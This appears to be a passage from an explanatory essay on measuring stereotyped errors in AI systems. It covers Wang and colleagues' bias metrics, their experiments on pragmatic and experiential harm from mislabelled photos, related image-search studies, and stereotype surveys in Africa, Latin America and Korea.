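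A developer who tried to reduce such a metric could therefore produce more stereotyped errors. Since the 2017 metric treats the oven as a male object, a model's score improves when it wrongly adds ovens to photos of women. The directional metric correctly links ovens with women, but it links 96 of the 249 OpenImages stereotypes with a different gender than people do. Both metrics also average over neutral objects, so better results on bowls could offset worse results on ovens. Wang and colleagues infer this danger from the mismatch with human judgement and do not train a model to demonstrate it.

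The 2025 study's findings bear indirectly on the 2022 captioning study. The captioning study's score for ranking wrong words subtracts the same product of probabilities that the directional metric uses to decide which gender goes with an object. The 2025 study did not test that score, and words in captions may behave differently from object labels. But a strong statistical link is evidently an unreliable sign of a stereotype, so the captioning procedure needs the human reader at the end.

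### Predicting stereotypes from words

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to how people use them. They trained several kinds of classifier on embeddings from BERT, an early language model, to tell which OpenImages objects were stereotypes. The best reached a ROC AUC of 74%. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen stereotyped object a higher score than a randomly chosen object without a stereotype, so guessing would give 50%. Telling which gender a stereotype concerned was easier, at 85%.

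The classifiers made some odd mistakes, such as missing the handbag. But some of the shortfall may come from the labels. About ten people rated each object, so even a second group of people would not reproduce the labels exactly.

Newer language models may well do better. Wang and her coauthors would still prefer to ask people, because people can explain and reflect on their answers, and their answers depend on who they are. The cat explanations support this argument, since a correct prediction that cats are linked with women would not reveal whether the link is an insult or a harmless belief about pets. The argument is weaker as a reason to avoid models entirely, because a model could shortlist objects for people to judge, which would leave more money for larger panels.

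### When no output is simply wrong

In text generation, there is often no correct answer to compare an output with, whereas an oven is either in a photo or not. Wang and colleagues think researchers have made the same mistake with text, by treating every gendered association as harmful. They list eight papers on removing gender bias from word embeddings and find that all eight methods would apparently give as much weight to removing gender associations from "table" and "apple" as from "homemaker" and "doll". It is also unclear whether the result should match the world as it is, the world as it ought to be, or what people expect.

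The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to amplify or reduce bias. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns and occupations in sentences. With an equal split between *he* and *she* as the baseline, the model's choice of pronoun amplified bias by 0.137. With US employment statistics as the baseline, the same outputs scored −0.125, which counts as a reduction.

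Asking people which associations are stereotypes narrows the question of what a model should write, though it doesn't settle it. Several recent projects have surveyed people well beyond the United States. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 410 people by phone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Participants named common stereotypes in their country and rated how offensive and how widespread each one was. This produced 3,534 stereotypes in English, many of them about ethnic groups that existing lists overlook. The Swahili part shares only four identity terms with an earlier multilingual list and adds 168. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English translation. This is a concern for projects such as *AfriStereo* (2025), which translated its French survey answers into English before testing models.

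The answers also depend on whether a stereotype concerns the rater's own group. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025), Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues had 83 people, mostly Latin Americans, rate from 1 to 5 how well known various associations were in their region. Positive associations about the raters' own nationality averaged 4.27 and negative ones 3.51, while associations about other nationalities averaged about 3.5 either way. Ivetta and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to confirm negative stereotypes about themselves. But only the ratings of positive associations about their own nationality stand out, so people may instead be unusually ready to confirm positive stereotypes about themselves.

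People who have lived with a stereotype may notice subtler cases of it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities tried to provoke language models into biased answers. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as inferior to those from universities in Seoul, and the participants drew on their experience of this discrimination to devise their strategies. The work gave them a greater sense of agency, but it also caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group. Since all 20 were targets of the stereotype, the study cannot show what outsiders would have missed.

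Even with good local judgements, a score can treat opposite errors the same. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, had native speakers identify stereotypes in Reddit posts in four languages and kept only the posts on which all three annotators agreed. Six language models then chose repeatedly between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version. A model gets the maximum score of 1 whether it picks the stereotype ten times out of ten or never. Sun therefore warns that the score measures how one-sided a model's choices are, not whether the model endorses stereotypes or does social harm.

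## What stereotyped errors do to the people who see them

Once people have said which errors fit a stereotype, researchers can test whether those errors harm anyone. Wang and colleagues did this in three experiments, looking for two kinds of harm. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change for the worse in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. Experiential harm is a negative feeling, such as being upset or ashamed, that a person reports when they see an error.

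The idea of pragmatic harm follows social psychology's standard division between stereotypes (beliefs), prejudice (attitudes) and discrimination (behaviour). Someone who believes that women are warm but not very competent may feel protective towards them and then pass them over for promotion. But a stereotype need not do harm. *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the 2025 paper, gives the example of the belief that children are bad drivers.

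The idea of experiential harm comes from work on microaggressions. The philosopher Regina Rini defines these as small insults or indignities that each seem minor but contribute to serious harm to an oppressed group. They are often unintentional, so the concept applies easily to software errors. The researchers admit that they first considered only pragmatic harm because they wanted an "objective" measure, and that they later came to see this as their own bias.

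### A photo search with three mistakes

To look for pragmatic harm, the researchers asked 600 online workers, half of them women, to imagine searching their own phone for a photo of someone with a particular object. The results page had eight photos, five correct and three wrong, and each had a label showing whether the object was in it. The wrong photos were real errors by an image recognition model.

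In one version of the experiment, the search was for "oven". The three wrong photos showed women in the stereotype-reinforcing condition and men in the stereotype-violating one. The neutral condition used the same photos as the reinforcing one but changed the search to "bowl", which was possible because every photo with an oven also had a bowl. The other version used hair dryers, with toothbrushes as the neutral object.

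People described the page in a few sentences, did two labelling tasks, looked at the page again and answered questions. This gave 11 measures. Four were beliefs: who uses the objects, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm women are and how competent they are. Five were attitudes: admiration, pity, disgust and envy towards women, and benevolent sexism, which is a patronising kind of goodwill. Two were behaviours: the tags and captions people wrote for new pictures. Online workers often do such labelling for pay, so a stereotype that affected their labels could end up in another model's training data.

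None of the measures differed significantly between conditions after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The captions are the weakest part of the evidence. People interpreted the instructions in the oven version so differently that the researchers could not use the results. For the hair dryer version, the paper gives an average warmth score of 6.75 for women in the reinforcing condition, and every other warmth score in the table is between 0.77 and 1.30. The 6.75 is probably a misprint, since the paper reports no significant difference.

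### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Each condition had 100 people per object, or 200 with both objects combined. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

That is about 0.4 for 100 people per group and 0.28 for 200. With a difference of 0.4, the average person in one group would score higher than about 66% of the other group. The correction for multiple tests raises these thresholds, to about 0.52 and 0.36 if it covered ten measures and only one effect was real. The result is therefore evidence against large immediate effects but provides little evidence about small ones.

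The questions could detect differences between men and women. In their draft, Wang and colleagues report that women tended more than men to see women as homemakers, by about 2 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and scored 0.28 lower on a five-point sexism scale.

But two features of the design made an effect harder to find. The labels showed which photos were wrong, so the page gave people no reason to conclude that women use ovens. And for two of the measures, the researchers added the scores for the stereotyped and neutral objects. If the oven page linked women with ovens as strongly as the bowl page linked them with bowls, the totals would match even though both pages had changed people's beliefs. The neutral comparison tests only whether a stereotype has an effect beyond that of seeing any object paired with women.

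Wang and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that such errors are harmless. They think pragmatic harm is probably too diffuse and slow for a single-session experiment to detect, and that long-term observational studies would suit it better. This is plausible, but the experiment does not support it, because the result would have been the same whether the harm builds up over years or does not exist.

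### Experiments that did change minds

In their draft, Wang and colleagues describe two of several earlier experiments that found skewed images shift beliefs. In 2015, Matthew Kay and colleagues found that search results with a manipulated gender balance accounted for about 7% of a person's opinion about the share of women in an occupation. In 2021, Danaë Metaxa and colleagues found that such estimates rose by roughly 5%, with great variation, as the share of women in the results went from 10% to 50% to 90%. The 2025 paper also cites this research as evidence that biased results reduce people's sense of belonging. But the draft reports an average effect of 0.146 on a seven-point scale of how inclusive an occupation seemed, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.45, which includes zero. It adds that these feelings depended on the participant's gender, so the average may hide a real effect.

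Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose jobs that most Americans know nothing about, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They showed 130 people image results that were either 90% men or evenly balanced. People who saw balanced results picked a woman as the more likely member of the profession 58% of the time, compared with 31% for those who saw mostly men, and were also more likely to choose a female candidate for the job. The difference arose mainly because the balanced pictures weakened people's existing assumption that these workers were men. The male-heavy pictures did not significantly change that assumption, although they did in a follow-up with 137 people.

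In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 people ran Google searches. Some looked for pictures of 22 occupations, some for written descriptions of them, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated the gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). People who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from neutral than either other group did. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which scored −0.62 after picture searches and −0.32 after text searches. Results from a test of unconscious associations were in the same direction, even three days later, but Guilbeault and colleagues call them only suggestive.

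These findings are compatible with the null result on ovens. People who have never heard of a peruker have little information besides the pictures. Most people already know the stereotype about women and ovens, so one more page adds little. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, because Guilbeault's team used familiar jobs. But their participants ran 22 searches themselves, and nobody labelled the results as mistakes.

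The studies also measured different outcomes. In the earlier experiments, researchers mostly asked people who does the jobs shown in the pictures, while most of Wang's measures tested whether seeing three wrong photos had changed people's view of women in general. Together, the experiments suggest that skewed images shift narrow beliefs slightly, and shift them more where people know little to begin with, but they do not show that such images make anyone think less of women.

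*GLEaN* (2026) measures a different outcome, trust in AI. After people saw evidence of bias in AI-generated images, their average trust in AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13. This drop doesn't show whether their views of the groups in the pictures changed. Kim and colleagues cite other experiments in which people made more stereotyped judgements after interacting with biased AI systems. An extended interaction may well have more influence than a mislabelled photo.

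Repeated exposure could also affect people more than a single session does. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators exaggerate existing gender gaps between occupations. For stereotypically female jobs, the share of men in the generated images was 5.61 percentage points lower than in US labour data. Regular users will see that skew many times, but the effects might add up or wear off.

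### How harmful people say the errors are

The evidence for experiential harm is stronger. Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how personally harmful they found different kinds of error, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The stereotyped objects were the oven, the hair dryer, the necktie and the baseball glove. On average, people rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.62 points more harmful than neutral ones.

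A larger experiment, with 300 people, used 40 stereotyped objects and 20 neutral ones from OpenImages. Its questions were more specific and covered feeling upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed, terms from a standard mood questionnaire. The average difference in ratings between reinforcing and neutral errors was 0.50. Women and men gave quite different answers in both experiments. In the table, a positive number means people rated the first kind of error as more harmful.

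| Errors compared | Participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing and neutral | 100 | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing and violating | 100 | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing and neutral | 300 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Violating and neutral | 300 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcing and violating | 300 | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women found errors worse when they fitted a stereotype, while in the larger experiment men found errors worse when they went against one. The differences are modest, since even 1.06 points is about 12% of the scale.

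Wang and colleagues interpret the women's ratings as evidence of harm to members of the stereotyped group. But a breakdown of the smaller experiment in their draft suggests that the ratings reflect more than the hurt of being stereotyped themselves. Women rated errors that fit stereotypes about men, such as a tie wrongly detected on a man, 1.05 points worse than neutral errors, and errors that fit stereotypes about women 1.06 points worse. They may see both kinds of stereotype as parts of the same hierarchy, or they may dislike stereotyping whoever the target is.

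The experiments differed in method as well as in outcome, so they don't show that stereotyped errors hurt feelings but leave beliefs alone. In the test for pragmatic harm, each person saw one page and had to work out what had gone wrong. In the tests for experiential harm, the researchers told people what kind of error had occurred, and each person rated several kinds. That design is more sensitive, but people can also more easily guess which contrast the researchers care about. Someone who would barely notice an error in a real search might still call it harmful when asked. The draft compares this situation to reading about AI errors in the news.

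Researchers can get closer to an actual reaction by measuring mood before and after exposure. Kim and colleagues did this with the 20 Koreans who tried to provoke biased answers, using a Korean version of the same mood questionnaire along with self-esteem scales. But their sessions lasted at least two hours, so some of the stress may have come from the work. On the other hand, they turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so they may have left out the people the stereotypes would have hurt most.

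Wang's participants were again American women and men, most of them White. Wang and colleagues expect stereotyped errors about race to also seem worse than neutral ones, but they do not expect the contrast between reinforcing and violating errors to hold for race.

### Lipstick on a man

To understand why stereotype-violating errors bothered men, the researchers divided the 40 stereotyped objects into 13 that people can wear and 27 that they can't. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so it can suggest an explanation but not confirm one.

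For non-wearable objects, women rated reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse than violating ones, and men rated the two almost equally (−0.03). For wearable objects, ratings shifted towards violating errors being worse, by 0.69 points among women and 0.94 among men. If those shifts are relative to the non-wearable objects, men rated violating errors 0.97 points worse than reinforcing ones for wearables (−0.03 − 0.94), and women rated them 0.20 points worse (0.49 − 0.69).

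Those averages mostly reflect feminine items. People associate nine of the 13 wearables with women, including lipstick, necklaces and perfume, and only four with men: the tie, the suit, the cowboy hat and the football helmet. The coefficients in the draft by Wang and colleagues give separate estimates for the two sets. Men rated errors involving feminine items about 1.04 points worse on men than on women, and errors involving masculine items about 0.78 points worse on women than on men. Women rated both kinds of error worse on men, by about 0.42 points for feminine items and about 0.32 points for masculine items, even though masculine items on men fit the stereotype.

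Wang and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is precarious manhood, the idea that men have to keep proving their masculinity and become anxious when something threatens it. The other is transphobia, in the form of discomfort when what someone wears does not match their perceived gender.

Neither explanation fully fits the results. Threatened masculinity can explain why men objected to lipstick on a man, but it less clearly explains why they objected to a tie on a woman. Discomfort with crossing gender lines would explain both of the men's reactions, but women showed it only for feminine items. Men minded masculine items more on women than on men, which contradicts the simpler idea that people most mind errors about their own gender.

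The researchers did not ask about masculinity or attitudes to trans people, so they could not test either explanation. Some people may also have given high ratings because an obviously silly mistake irritated them. Others may have felt concern rather than hostility, because they expected people to mock the man in the photo.

### Whose reports should count

The motive matters because Wang and colleagues do not want to give every report of harm equal weight. They start from standpoint epistemology, the view that disadvantaged people can know things about their position that others tend to miss. They also draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which includes cases where prejudice makes listeners believe a speaker less than they should. People have often dismissed what women say as emotion, so researchers have reason to take women's reports of harm seriously.

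The results on wearable objects led the researchers to qualify this. If men are distressed by lipstick on a man because of transphobia or a fragile idea of manhood, preventing such errors for their sake would accommodate intolerance. Wang and colleagues would therefore give such reports of harm less weight, and they conclude that harm can't be the only guide to which errors developers should fix.

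Critics could object that researchers then decide whose feelings count, believing the reports that match their view of who is oppressed and explaining away the others, in this case with an untested theory. A man who felt ashamed could say that the researchers had discounted his word because he is a man, which is close to what Fricker warned about.

The best reply is that weighting women's and men's reactions equally is also a decision. In the 300-person experiment, equal weighting makes their reactions cancel out, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that it makes no difference whether an error reinforces or violates a stereotype. A developer can accept that the men were upset and still ask whether the reason for their distress is a good reason to change the system.

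This reply works only if the same test applies to everyone. If women objected to lipstick on a man out of intolerance, their objections would then count for less too. Wang and colleagues go further in their draft and speak of prioritising the harms that certain marginalised groups experience. The objection is stronger against that approach, because it ranks people by group before anyone has looked at their reasons. Researchers would have to collect those reasons to judge them. In their first survey, Wang and her co-authors asked people why they found a stereotype harmful, but they report no such reasons for the ratings of errors.

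Low ratings need the same scrutiny, because people who report no harm may not have noticed anything wrong. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender bias in image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise biased results.

### Feelings and a group's standing

Even well-weighted feelings may not measure representational harm if it is defined as harm to a group's standing in society. A stereotype could lower that standing without upsetting anybody if everyone accepts it, and many people could be upset by an error that doesn't change how anyone treats the group. For Chien and Danks, the women's ratings would come close to direct evidence of harm. Under the group definition, the ratings are at best indirect evidence, useful because people who have been harmed by a stereotype may be good at recognising a damaging one. Pragmatic harm is closer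 to the group definition, since a group's standing depends on how others see and treat its members, but Wang's experiment found no significant effect of this kind.

Research on AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, shows a similar gap between users and groups. For *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a separate team interviewed 12 users about companions with a stated race. The users disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypes, and some expected stereotyped behaviour and were not always pleased when it was missing. The team argues that evaluators should look beyond user satisfaction, because a portrayal that suits the user may still harm the community it represents.
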